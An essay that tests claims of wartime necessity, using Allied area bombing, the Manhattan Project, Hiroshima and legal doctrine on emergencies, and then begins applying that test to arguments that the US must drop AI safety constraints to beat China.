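Germany's arms output tripled after Albert Speer became armaments minister in early 1942, even as the bombing grew heavier. The American Survey recognised that output might have risen faster without the raids, so its staff traced production and trade in ten bombed cities. A raid usually caused a moderate setback, and output largely recovered within a few weeks. Most factories stood on the outskirts and escaped serious damage. German industry also had spare machines, and many plants worked only one shift, so managers could make up lost production. The Survey concluded that the RAF's city raids had made little difference to German war production before the autumn of 1944. The raids then became much heavier and did disrupt industry, but the German economy had so many other problems by then that the Survey could not say how much of the damage the raids caused.

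The economic historian Adam Tooze thinks Bomber Command's repeated attacks on the cities of the Ruhr between March and July 1943 achieved far more than this. As HistoryNet reports his argument, the raids wiped out a hard-won increase in steel output, left the war economy 400,000 tons short each month and caused a shortage of steel components throughout Germany. WW2Today's *Bomber Command* adds that they forced a large cut in ammunition production. Tooze concludes that Bomber Command stopped Speer's "miracle in its tracks".

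The Survey estimated that the 1943 attack cut Ruhr steel output by about 10 per cent, and output did not fully recover that year. In their records, German steelmakers attributed more of the loss to air-raid alerts than to bomb damage. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a modest fall in steel output could stop the growth of an arms industry that was counting on more steel. But the effect did not last. The index of arms output in Tooze's own book, *The Wages of Destruction*, rose from 100 when Speer took office to 230 in February 1944 and 330 that July.

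If Tooze is right, area bombing could seriously harm German industry for some months, but that is a poor argument for bombing cities outside the Ruhr. HistoryNet notes that no more than half of the British raids at the height of the campaign were aimed at the Ruhr, and that in July the bombers moved on to Hamburg. A commander trying to stop steel production would have kept going back to the Ruhr.

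### Oil and railways

In May 1944 American bombers began attacking Germany's synthetic oil plants, and they kept returning to them. In September the Allies also began heavy attacks on the railways and canals of western Germany. The table compares the Survey's findings on these campaigns with its finding on the Ruhr in 1943.

| Target | What the Survey measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
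| Ruhr, 1943 | Steel output | 100 per cent | About 90 per cent |
| Oil plants, 1944 | Synthetic oil per month | 316,000 tons | 17,000 tons in September |
| Oil plants, 1944 | Synthetic aviation fuel per month | 175,000 tons | 5,000 tons in September |
| Railways, 1944–45 | Freight cars loaded per week | 900,000 | 214,000 in early March |

By December 1944 the German army was so short of fuel that its attack in the Ardennes relied on capturing Allied stocks. Early the next year, Soviet troops overran 1,200 German tanks that had gathered on the Vistula and could not move for lack of fuel. The Survey judged that the attack on transport was the decisive blow to the German economy.

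This does not show that Britain could have won the same way in 1942. At Leuna, the largest oil plant, repair crews repeatedly restored production, and it took 22 attacks to hold output to an average of 9 per cent of capacity. Earlier attacks on particular industries had failed. In October 1943 the Americans lost 62 of the 228 bombers they sent against the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt, and the Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production. The Americans needed long-range fighters and a far larger force before such attacks could work.

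Attacks on factories and railways also killed many civilians. Only about a fifth of the bombs aimed at precise targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Harmon puts French casualties in the railway raids before the Normandy landings at 10,000. He says Churchill resisted the campaign for this reason until he gave way to Roosevelt and Eisenhower.

### Morale

The city raids were supposed to work mainly through morale, which the Survey's morale division studied directly. *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on German Morale* (1947) draws on interviews with 3,711 civilians in 34 towns, held in June and July 1945, and on captured letters and official reports about the public mood. Some towns had never been bombed and others had been hit with tens of thousands of tons of bombs, so the researchers could compare people's attitudes with how heavily their towns had been bombed.

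People in bombed towns were more frightened, more fatalistic and readier to surrender, although British leaders might have expected from London's experience that the raids would stiffen resistance. By the beginning of 1944 three-quarters of Germans thought the war was lost, though other military events had done more than bombing to convince them. Morale differed most between unbombed and lightly bombed towns, and it was no lower in the most heavily bombed towns than in towns of the same size that had been bombed much less. The researchers thought this was partly because exhausted people became apathetic and easier to control, and partly because the most demoralised had left.

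Germans talking to American officials a few weeks after the surrender had good reason to say that they had stopped believing in Hitler long before, so the interviews may exaggerate the loss of faith. The most important finding is about behaviour, which the researchers could check against wartime records. Productivity fell somewhat, but most people kept working. In 1944 the Gestapo arrested about one German adult in 1,200 for a political or religious offence, and few people were willing to risk open opposition. Cherwell had predicted that losing their homes would break the Germans' spirit, and to a considerable extent it did, but the war continued.

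Hamburg came closest to proving him right. In late July and early August 1943 the RAF destroyed about a third of the city's houses in three nights of attacks. Speer told Hitler that a series of such raids might end the war quickly, and the Survey found some indication that Hitler agreed. But no later raid caused the same shock, and Germany fought on for another 21 months.

### Guns and men kept at home

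A better defence of the raids is that Germany had to keep men and equipment at home to meet them. EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022) reproduces German answers to Allied interrogators, which put anti-aircraft guns at some 30 per cent of all guns produced in 1944 and anti-aircraft shells at some 20 per cent of the heavier ammunition. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Airpower and Morality* (2006) quotes Speer as saying that the air war opened a second front long before the invasion of France, and that it tied up 10,000 guns, hundreds of thousands of troops and half of Germany's electronics industry. Harmon counts 850,000 able-bodied men and more than a million other people in air defence, firefighting and repair work.

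This was a large contribution to the war, but it is hard to say how much of it was due to area bombing. Germany was defending itself against all the bombers, including those that attacked factories and oil plants, and one of the oil plants, Leuna, had the heaviest concentration of anti-aircraft guns in Europe. The threat to every city did force the Germans to spread their guns more thinly, but a threat to every important factory and railway junction would have had much the same effect. The figures for guns and ammunition also come from 1944, when the bombing was many times heavier than in 1942.

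The bombing used up British resources too. Britain devoted 40 to 50 per cent of its war production to its air forces as a whole, and the Survey put British losses in the air war at more than 22,000 aircraft and 79,000 men. The bombing kept guns in Essen that Germany could have used against Soviet tanks, but British factories might have built more tanks for the Soviet army if they had made fewer bombers. The diversion argument therefore needs an estimate of the net gain, which requires figures for both sides.

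### Whether attacking civilians wins wars

Lazar (2013), in *Necessity and non-combatant immunity*, looks at the evidence from other wars. Several philosophers argue that attacks on civilians are wrong because they are never necessary, a claim much like Bellamy's. Lazar complains that they treat this as obvious when it is a factual claim that needs checking.

The best evidence for it comes from Robert Pape's study of 40 bombing campaigns between 1917 and 1991. Pape distinguishes bombing meant to make civilians or their government give in by punishing civilians from bombing meant to deny the enemy the means to fight. He concludes that punishment did not work in any of the campaigns, and that bombing civilians has never made them rise against their government. States will bear very heavy losses for interests they regard as vital, and people under attack are too busy surviving to organise a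 revolt.

Lazar thinks this evidence covers too few kinds of attack. During the Boer War, for example, the British burned farms and interned the guerrillas' families, and more than 45,000 people died of disease in the camps. The Boer leader Schalk Burger named hunger and the deaths of women and children as the reasons for surrender. The Allied blockade in the First World War may have killed 400,000 civilians, and Lazar has no doubt that it hastened Germany's defeat. In a study of Chechnya, Jason Lyall compared villages that Russian artillery had shelled at random with similar villages that it had not. In the 90 days after the shelling, insurgent attacks from the shelled villages fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.5, while those from the others fell only from 2.15 to 2.05.

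Lazar also cites work by Alexander Downes and Kathryn McNabb Cochran on about 200 wars over two centuries. They judged that attacking civilians was probably an important part of the attacker's victory in 30 per cent of the wars of attrition where it happened, and contributed at least partly in 45 per cent. States that fought wars of attrition without attacking civilians won 40 per cent of the time. Lazar reasons that states usually attack civilians when they are already losing, so if they then do about as well as other states, the attacks are probably helping.

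The inference is weaker than he suggests, because attacking civilians on a large scale often takes strength. An army has to surround a city before it can starve it, and the Allies bombed German cities most heavily when Germany was nearly beaten. Some of the victories in the figures must belong to states that would have won without attacking civilians.

Even so, Lazar is right that "never" is too strong. But his examples are less help to a defender of Bomber Command, because in most of them the attacker physically controlled the population or cut off its food. Britain was trying to frighten the subjects of a dictatorship into stopping a war, and that method has the worst record. Lazar cites a comment from the philosopher Jeff McMahan that the success of such attacks depends heavily on the kind of government they are used against, since a dictator is unlikely to care much about the deaths of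 his civilians.

Lazar suggests that Britain's area bombing may have met the necessity condition on the evidence of the time, because the RAF had tried to bomb accurately and failed. But that failure ruled out only one alternative, and Britain had others through its navy, army and alliances.

### Arguments for a later date

Walzer dates the end of the emergency to the summer of 1942, when Churchill wrote that other possibilities had opened. Someone who accepts Walzer's doctrine can still say this date is too early, because those possibilities were a long way from victory and several might have failed.

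The Eastern Front is the best reason to think the emergency lasted longer than Walzer says. In autumn 1942 the German army was fighting its way into Stalingrad. If the Soviet Union had collapsed, Germany could have moved most of its army west, and the British and Americans might never have been able to land in France. On this view the emergency lasted until the German surrender at Stalingrad in February 1943, or until Germany's last major offensive in the east failed at Kursk that July.

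The earlier calculation for Cherwell's plan assumed that the Allies had an even chance of winning without it. If the other generous figures stay the same, the plan passes when that chance is below about 26 per cent. A pessimist could honestly have put the chance that low in September 1942. So the danger in the east matters, at least to someone who weighs expected harms and uses the lower of Hurka's weights. Walzer's own standard is stricter, since a one-in-four chance of winning without the crime is surely a reasonable chance of another way. The plan also fails on a sober reader's estimate of what bombing could do, even if the Allies had no other hope.

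Counting the Battle of the Atlantic would extend the emergency to about May 1943. German submarines were most successful in November and December 1942, and Britain could neither feed itself nor receive an American army if it lost the shipping routes. But the Survey found that warships working with long-range, radar-equipped patrol bombers defeated the submarines the following spring. Raids on the submarine bases achieved little, because the bombs could not penetrate 12 feet of concrete. A worse threat in the Atlantic therefore strengthened the case for sending aircraft out to sea instead of to German cities. Churchill had made a similar choice in March 1941, when he switched Bomber Command to the war against submarines.

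An army in training with a plan to invade is already one of the "other possibilities", so a critic who moves the date to June 1944 for lack of a second front in France reads that phrase too strictly. The Survey says that the main Allied plan was to invade in the spring of 1944 after winning control of the air. American fighters, not city raids, did the most to win that control early in 1944, when they escorted bombers to aircraft factories in daylight and shot down the German fighters that came up to meet them. On the day of the landings, according to German air generals, the Luftwaffe had 80 operational planes to oppose them.

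Until that front existed, bombing was the main direct help Britain could give the Soviet Union, apart from supply convoys. In July 1941 Churchill had promised Stalin that he would use air power to take some of the strain off him. Air & Space Forces Magazine argues that the Western Allies had to show Moscow they were not sitting out the war, or risk a separate peace. That worry supports a date in the summer of 1943, by which time the Soviet army was winning and had little reason to make terms, or June 1944 at the latest. It is a serious argument for continuing to bomb Germany, but, like Churchill's promises in Moscow, it does not show that the bombers had to aim at houses.

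Supporters of area bombing can reply that the bombers could hit little other than cities. Butt's study had shown how inaccurate the night raids were, and the American losses over Schweinfurt suggest that precise bombing by day was not workable until fighters could escort the bombers all the way. This would justify area bombing until early 1944 if the only question were what to do with the bombers. But Walzer asks how the Allies could win the war, and they did not have to use the bombers if they were useful only for killing civilians.

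Some arguments imply that the emergency lasted until Germany surrendered. Air & Space Forces Magazine asks how anyone could have known that Germany was beaten while it was firing V-2 rockets and working on an atomic bomb. Harmon lists similar worries, including the 300,000 casualties that the Soviet army would suffer in taking Berlin and the danger that 850,000 men in German air defence would be freed to fight on the ground. These were real dangers, but a government can be unsure that it has won and still have a reasonable chance of winning by lawful means. The Allies could also bomb the new weapons' own sites. The Survey found that bombing the launching sites appreciably delayed the V-1, the flying bomb that preceded the V-2.

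Events on the Eastern Front and in the Atlantic are fair grounds for moving Walzer's date to the spring of 1943. This would change the verdict on relatively few raids, because most of the bombing came later. Hamburg burned that summer, after the new date. The Allies dropped 150,700 tons of bombs on Germany in 1943, and 481,400 tons in the second half of 1944 alone. Raids in the added months would still have to pass the tests of necessity and prospect of success.

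### What hindsight can change

The surveys can show whether the bombing worked, and anyone who now proposes to bomb a dictatorship into surrender has to explain why it would succeed this time. But the surveys came too late to guide the people who ordered the raids, and it would be unfair to judge the decisions of 1942 by interviews held in 1945. The failure of the raids does not by itself show that leaders were unreasonable to order them. Lazar imagines an army that searches three towns for the enemy's leaders and finds them in the last. The deaths in the first two towns turn out to be pointless, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

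Hindsight can also reveal a less harmful option that nobody recognised. Allied planners debated attacking Germany's power stations but held back, partly because they thought the Germans could make up losses in one region by switching power from another. The Survey found they were wrong. Destroying 45 large plants would have removed almost 40 per cent of Germany's generating capacity, and German officials had secretly worried that the Allies would discover how vulnerable the network was. If the planners had looked carefully and made an honest mistake, this discovery does not make them culpable for missing the option.

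A good result does not prove that a measure was necessary. If Tooze is right about the Ruhr, the raids there were useful, but Britain may still have had a less harmful use for the same aircraft. The raids' success in 1943 also does not make up for the lack of evidence in February 1942.

Later findings do bear on the original decision when they show what a proper search would have found at the time. The Survey's morale division reported that small trial studies of captured letters, foreign workers and prisoners of war had shown that the Allies could have measured the effect of bombing on German morale during the war. The Allied command was bombing people's homes to lower their morale, but it did not try to collect such figures or use the early ones that existed.

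Leaders also learned, or could have learned, from results as the war went on. In a letter to the Air Ministry on 7 December 1943, Harris claimed that his Lancaster bombers alone could bring Germany to surrender by 1 April 1944 if they flew about 3,400 sorties a month against major cities. They flew nearly that many and lost 681 aircraft, but on 1 April Germany was nowhere near surrender. That failure could not have guided decisions in 1942, but everyone who approved a city raid in the last year of the war could have taken it into account.

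## When necessity lapses or is of one's own making

A harmful measure can pass both tests when a government adopts it and fail them a year later, because the threat has shrunk or a milder way of meeting it has appeared. The government should then stop. But a large measure needs staff, factories and money, and by the time the original reason has gone, many people have their own reasons to continue. Officers owe their rank to the programme, and engineers want to see it work.

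Money already spent also matters to the decision to continue, but only because it reduces the cost of finishing. Suppose a government has spent $9 billion on a weapon and needs another $1 billion to finish it when it learns that the threat has disappeared. The $9 billion is gone whatever happens next, so it is no reason to continue. But the government can now have the weapon for $1 billion instead of $10 billion, so a weaker reason will justify finishing it than would have justified starting it. This reasoning does not apply to the harm the weapon would do, because nearly all of that harm comes when someone uses it. The case for using the weapon therefore has to be just as strong as it was at the start.

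Once the necessity has lapsed, a weaker reason for the measure can easily become its new aim. Nobody has to announce the change, since the staff's daily work stays the same. The purpose of British city bombing changed in this way after July 1942, from avoiding defeat to winning sooner, and that of the American atomic bomb project did so two years later.

### The atomic bomb project after the German threat

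The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, began because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. Walzer argues that the scientists sought out the assignment, in reply to the writer Dwight Macdonald, who claimed in August 1945 that they had all accepted it because they thought of themselves as technicians. Many were refugees from Europe who knew what a Nazi victory would mean, and they urged President Roosevelt to match the German work. They had a good case under both conditions. The only known defence against a German bomb was the threat to reply with another, and building one as a deterrent would not in itself kill anybody.

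| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1939 | Albert Einstein signs a letter warning Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb |
| November 1944 | The Allies discover that German scientists have made little progress |
| 24 December 1944 | The physicist Joseph Rotblat leaves the project and sails for Britain |
| 8 May 1945 | Germany's surrender takes effect |
| 16 July 1945 | The Americans test the first bomb in New Mexico |
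| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The Americans bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki |

Walzer says that the discovery of November 1944 ended the scientists' supreme emergency, but that they had largely finished their work by the time they could have known. He is a little too lenient, because eight months remained before the first test. Einstein, who took no part in building the bomb, later said that he would "never have lifted a finger" if he had known that the Germans would fail. His regret does not show that he was wrong in 1939, when a reasonable person could have feared a German bomb. The scientists still at work in December 1944 were in a different position, because the evidence had changed and they could still stop.

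The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that he joined the Manhattan Project to deter Hitler from using an atomic bomb. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat does not vouch for the exact words, but if he understood them correctly, at least one person in charge had found a new aim before the old one had lapsed. Rotblat also reasoned that if the Americans were taking so long, the Germans were unlikely to get there first. He stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut, as he explains in an interview quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up their project long before, and he asked to leave. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would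 fail.

Rotblat later asked why others with the same motive had stayed. Most often, they said they were curious whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some were willing to wait until the end of the war with Japan, because the bomb might save American lives. A few agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no scruples and were content to let other people decide. He was writing forty years later about colleagues he had left, so he may have judged the proportions unfairly. But a scientist who put off the debate until after the test would have no power over the bomb by the time he joined the debate.

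Rotblat could not raise this with his colleagues. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, the project's main laboratory, produced a dossier accusing him of planning to take the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. Rotblat showed that its details were false, and the chief admitted that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat let people think that he was worried about his wife in Poland. He was the only one who had acted on the news, and the security rules kept him from prompting others to think about it.

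Roosevelt's government could have defended its decision to continue work on the bomb. It was still fighting Japan, the bomb was nearly ready, and a finished bomb would kill no one while it was in storage. These were fair reasons to complete the work, and may have been good enough. But they were new reasons and concerned a different enemy, which Walzer says had never threatened peace and freedom as the Nazis had. Anyone who gave them in November 1944 should have had to show anew that the bomb was necessary, this time against Japan.

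### Hiroshima and America's war aims

President Truman said in a radio address on 9 August 1945 (Walzer dates it to the 12th) that the Americans had used the bomb against people who had attacked Pearl Harbor without warning and had starved and executed prisoners, and that they had used it to shorten the war. Walzer objects that this justification makes the rights of ordinary people depend on what their government has done. If Japan had shortened the war by destroying San Francisco, Truman would have called it a crime, and Walzer cannot see what the people of Hiroshima had done to lose their protection.

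Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had a better argument. By the summer of 1945 Japan had lost the war, but its military leaders would not accept unconditional surrender. They had more than two million soldiers, and hoped to inflict such heavy losses on an invasion that the Americans would negotiate. On Okinawa the Americans had just suffered almost 80,000 casualties in three months, and had taken only 10,600 prisoners from a garrison of 120,000. Truman's advisers thought the war might last until late 1946 and cause up to a million more American casualties, a figure historians have since disputed. They expected Japanese losses to be much higher. The ordinary bombing would also continue, and one fire raid on Tokyo in March had killed about 100,000 people. Stimson wrote that nobody in his position, with a weapon that might save so many lives, "could have failed to use it".

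Walzer agrees that the deaths of several million people would be a great evil, and that extreme measures might be justified to avert it. He objects that the Americans themselves were going to cause the deaths. The argument for bombing in 1940 was that if Britain did not bomb cities, Germany would win and slaughter its opponents. It had the form "if we don't do x, they will do y". Stimson argued that if the Americans did not drop the atomic bomb, they would burn more cities and invade, which has the form "if we don't do x, we will do y". James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, argued the same way when he defended the bombs as killing fewer people than further fire raids would have. A kidnapper could use this reasoning to claim that he has to cut off a hostage's finger because otherwise he will shoot her.

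The Americans had to invade only if they insisted on unconditional surrender. Walzer thinks they should never have demanded it, because Japan's rulers were engaged in "a more ordinary sort of military expansion" and needed only to be defeated, not overthrown. If overthrowing them meant killing many thousands of people, the Americans had to settle for less. He concludes that they owed the Japanese "an experiment in negotiation", and that using the bomb without one was a double crime. National Review (2005) makes a similar point about the bomb's defenders, who compare it with an invasion but leave out a conditional surrender. A judge applying the necessity condition has to include changing the aim among the options.

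The argument works only if the government is free to give up the aim. Walzer says that a negotiated peace with Hitler was not morally imaginable, so the argument would not have worked for Germany. Whether Japan was so different is open to dispute. Arthur Compton, a scientific adviser to the American government, wrote of the millions of Chinese who had died in the Japanese invasion, which is hard to call ordinary. But even someone who thinks the militarists had to go can ask whether the terms had to be so harsh. Stimson had advised Truman in early July that Japan would be more likely to surrender if it could keep its emperor, which the Americans allowed in the end. That advice counts in Stimson's favour as a man, but it weakens his claim that there was no other option.

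Walzer also says little about the people who were dying outside Japan. Military Strategy Magazine credits the bombs with saving Chinese as well as American and Japanese lives. The Japanese army was still fighting in China, so for the people there, the argument did have the form "they will do y". Some of them would have died during an experiment in negotiation.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the two bombs will kill 150,000 people and end the war at once, and that 25,000 people die in Asia for every week the Japanese army stays in the field. The Americans can offer terms first and keep the bombs in reserve. Deaths from their own fire raids do not count against waiting, because they can suspend the raids. If all deaths count equally, an offer that stays open for a week is worth making when its chance of success is more than one in six, since 25,000 is a sixth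 of 150,000. For an offer that stays open for four weeks, the chance must be more than two in three. If each person whom the Americans deliberately kill counts as 100, the lower of Hurka's weights, these thresholds fall to 1 in 600 and 1 in 150.

A defender of the bombing could reply that an offer would have looked like weakness and encouraged the Japanese army to hold out, making waiting more harmful. Even so, anyone who thinks deliberately killing civilians is much worse than failing to save them should have wanted the Americans to make a short, clear offer first. The case for bombing at once is strongest if every death counts equally. The U.S. Naval Academy's *Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki Justified* defends the bombings while conceding that they fail the standard tests of proportionality and noncombatant immunity.

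### How the law treats a plea of necessity

Governments have claimed necessity too easily, and international law restricts the plea. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, published its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Article 25 lets a state excuse a breach of its obligations only if the breach was the "only way" to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously damage an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. A state loses the plea if it "contributed to the situation of necessity".

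The Commission reads "only way" strictly in its commentary. A state cannot plead necessity if other lawful means are available, even if they are "more costly or less convenient", and these include action it could take with other states. The commentary's example is the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, but said it did so only after everything else had failed, and no government protested.

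Article 25 would not have excused Hiroshima. The International Committee of the Red Cross points out that the laws of war already deal with emergencies, so a state cannot plead necessity for breaking them unless the rule in question allows it. Article 25 is still a useful model for testing a claim of necessity.

The International Court of Justice applied an earlier draft of this rule in 1997. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its part and later abandoned it, claiming that the dams would endanger Budapest's drinking water and the wildlife of the river plain. The judges accepted that these were essential interests but rejected nearly all the rest of Hungary's argument. The dangers were uncertain and mostly long-term. The judges said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain to occur,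 but that fear of a possible peril is not enough. Hungary could also have added gravel to the river to protect its bed, or purified the river water for Budapest, and the higher cost did not excuse it from doing so. The two countries were also in negotiations that might have changed the project without ending it.

The judges added that even if a state of necessity had existed, Hungary could not have relied on it, because Hungary had helped to bring it about. Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies. In 1983 it asked to slow the work down, mainly to save money, and in early 1989 it asked to speed the work up, three months before suspending it.

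This rule is harsher than ordinary morality. If a man carelessly sets fire to his house while his children are upstairs, he may surely break his neighbour's fence to reach them. His carelessness increases what he owes the neighbour afterwards, but it does not mean that he should let the children burn. A country's people are often like the children, since they did not choose the policy that endangered them. But the law has a good reason to be harsher, because governments would take less care to avoid causing crises if they could use those crises as an excuse.

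The same goes for British bombing in 1940. The RAF's pre-war decision to prepare for attacks on cities may deserve blame, but whether the bombing was necessary depends on the options that were left. Truman could still change his demands in the summer of 1945, so he could call off the danger of an invasion. If a leader can call off a danger, emergency measures against it fail the necessity condition outright, whoever created the danger. Two rivals in an AI race are an intermediate case, since neither can end the race alone.

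### Emergency powers and human rights

Human rights treaties let governments suspend some rights in an emergency, which lawyers call derogation. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applies, allows this only in a war or another emergency "threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. Mental Health Law Online's *Article 15 text* also includes a duty to tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what measures the government has taken and why. Some rules, such as the ban on torture, stay in force whatever the emergency.

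After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain used Article 15 to detain foreign terrorism suspects without charge or time limit when it could not deport them because they might face torture. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* records that several men were detained from December 2001 until March 2005. In 2004 eight of nine judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that there was an emergency, but the court ruled against the scheme. The European Court agreed in 2009. According to the summary in Law and Pluralism, it held that the measures were disproportionate because they discriminated without justification between foreigners and citizens.

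This difference in treatment bears on necessity as well as fairness. A British tribunal had seen the secret evidence and found that citizens posed a very significant threat too. The government dealt with them by other means, which made it hard to believe that foreigners had to be detained. The government answered that foreigners were the greater threat, that it was sensible to deal with the greatest threat first, and that detaining British Muslims might drive others to extremism. These are reasons for treating the two groups differently, but they do not show that milder controls would have failed. The detainees suggested several, including restrictions on suspects' movements and new offences of preparing for terrorism. The scheme also let a man go free if he left the country, and two detainees did so, one going to Morocco and the other to France. ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today*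 (2009) notes that Parliament abolished the scheme in 2005, and in the same year it introduced restrictions of the kind the detainees had proposed.

The government had also done little to end its need for the scheme. It held the men because it could not safely deport them, but the Court found no sign that it had asked Algeria or Jordan for promises of good treatment before the end of 2003. It received none until August 2005, after the men had been released. Perhaps an earlier request would also have failed. But two years is a long time to detain people without seeking such promises, and the delay resembles Truman's failure to try offering terms.

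Neglect by others can have the same effect. In the preface to the 2006 edition of his book, Walzer argues that an arms embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones had contained Saddam Hussein's Iraq after 1991, so the 2003 invasion was unnecessary. By the end, the Americans were doing almost all the work of containment. He puts most of the blame on the Bush administration, which wanted a war, but some on the states that opposed the war while doing nothing to maintain containment. People will soon say that a milder option has failed if it depends on one country that is tired of maintaining it.

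### A procedure for review

Both bodies of law expect emergency measures to end. Under Article 27 of the Commission's articles, an obligation comes back into force "if and to the extent" that the necessity has gone. If the danger has only shrunk, the state must resume obeying the rule as far as it can. The same article leaves open whether the state must compensate those it harmed, and Hungary accepted that it would have to even if its plea succeeded. Atlas of Torture reports that two other human rights treaties, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the American Convention on Human Rights, require emergency measures to have strict time limits and regular review.

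Before a government breaks a moral rule in an emergency, it should therefore write down the ground for the measure, the date of the next review, a finding that would end the measure, and the name of a reviewer who does not run it. The table gives entries that might have suited the two cases above. The dates are only suggestions.

| | Atomic bomb project | British detention scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Germany may build a bomb first | Foreign suspects whom Britain cannot deport threaten the life of the nation |
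| Date | Every six months | Every six months |
| Finding that would end it | German scientists have made little progress | Milder controls would contain the threat, or another country will safely take the men |
| Reviewer | Scientists and officials outside Groves's command | A court with the power to order release |

The ground for an emergency measure must be specific enough that events can show it no longer holds. The fear that Germany might build a bomb first could turn out to be false, but the claim that a bomb might help win the war would have kept the project going however the war changed. If the original ground lapses and someone offers a new one, the measure should stop unless it passes the tests of necessity and prospect of success again as a new proposal. Under this rule, supporters of the bomb would have had to argue openly in the winter of 1944 that it was necessary against Japan,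 and they might have won the argument. Officials could also have kept the laboratory open during the debate, since the serious harm lay in using the bomb.

A deadline forces someone to review an emergency measure, but it cannot ensure that the review is thorough. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 and extended it six times before it ended two years later. An extension can become a formality when the government only has to show that the danger persists. The reviewer should also ask what the measure has achieved and which alternatives the government has tried since the last review.

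Choosing the finding that would end the measure is harder. An enemy who knows what it is may try to fake it, as Germany might have done by hiding its laboratories, so the government may have to keep it secret from the public, though not from the reviewer. The finding should also be something investigators can look for. Germany had given up on a bomb long before the Allies found out, and the Allies had every reason to keep checking, because their own project depended on whether Germany was still pursuing one.

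Governments often object that outsiders know too little to second-guess them in a crisis. Rytter, in *Human Rights and Judicial Review in Times of Emergency or Crisis*, partly agrees, arguing that judges should be more cautious about assessing a threat than about reviewing the measures taken against it. The House of Lords divided the question in roughly this way in 2004, but its ruling did not bind the government, and the detainees remained in detention for some months more. A reviewer needs the power to stop the measure, or at least to make the government defend it in public within a few days. The reviewer also needs to hear from people inside the programme who think the reason for it has gone, and no security officer should be able to prevent this.

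## The emergency claim in the AI race, and what would be dropped

Some people argue that the United States must build the most powerful AI systems before China does, and that it cannot accept safety constraints that slow it down. These constraints are the tests, safeguards, containment measures and commitments to pause that limit how developers train or release an AI system. Judging this as an emergency claim requires knowing who is in danger, what the danger is, when it will arrive and which constraint must be dropped. Few people who talk about the race specify all four.

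### The danger of losing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the strongest case in 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his series Situational Awareness. He argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best human experts, will give whoever leads in it a decisive military advantage. Billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. A country one to three years behind would then be like Iraq in 1991, which had the world's fourth-largest army and lost a ground war in 100 hours to a coalition with far better technology. Its nuclear weapons might not protect it, because swarms of tiny drones could find and disable its missiles and submarines first. If AI systems rapidly improved themselves, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

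Aschenbrenner also thinks China could win, because it can make adequate chips, builds power stations much faster than America does, and could steal the key algorithms from poorly guarded American laboratories. A dictator with an army and police force of obedient robots would not have to fear coups and revolts, as past dictators did, so his rule might never end. Aschenbrenner expected AI to match human abilities in about 2027, and concluded that if America and its allies lose, "we risk it all".

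The Gulf War comparison needs much more support, because the coalition had already built its better weapons, while a country with superintelligence would still have to manufacture them. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown frictions could slow this down but still thinks the advantage would be decisive.

He wants much tighter security at the laboratories and a lead of perhaps two years, partly so that America can use some of that time for safety. He suggests that developers might need to stop for six months in the middle of the most dangerous period. He predicts that with a lead of only two months, America would race ahead without any caution, and even a narrow win would probably be a "pyrrhic victory". He offers this as a warning and does not ask anyone to drop safety constraints, so anyone who cites him in favour of dropping them has to make that part of the argument themselves.

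Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, also fears losing the race and wants caution. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that refusing to build the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast is reckless. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, says "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and proposes new legal limits on developers, including Anthropic. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that regulators could block the training of a model if they judged the risk unacceptable.

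American officials have talked more about the lead itself. Ye's *On War* (2024), a student paper, reports that in November 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build human-level AI. An executive order of January 2025 made it national policy to sustain America's "global AI dominance". The White House used the same phrase in March 2026, when it asked Congress to override state laws that hindered that goal and not to create a new federal AI regulator. According to Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), President Trump postponed an order that May inviting developers to submit advanced models for federal review before release. The scheme was voluntary, but he told reporters that America was leading China and he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way of that". He signed a weaker version on 2 June.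 By the autumn the administration had become somewhat more cautious, with an industry accord that, as Amodei notes, favoured giving outside evaluators access to developers' work.

These statements do not identify a disaster that would follow from losing the lead. A country can fall behind in an industry and remain safe and free. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks which capabilities the lead covers, how large it must be and how long it must last. He also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. He finds the claim of grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated".

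### Which constraints would go

"Dropping safety constraints" is as vague as "bombing Germany". It could mean any of four quite different measures.

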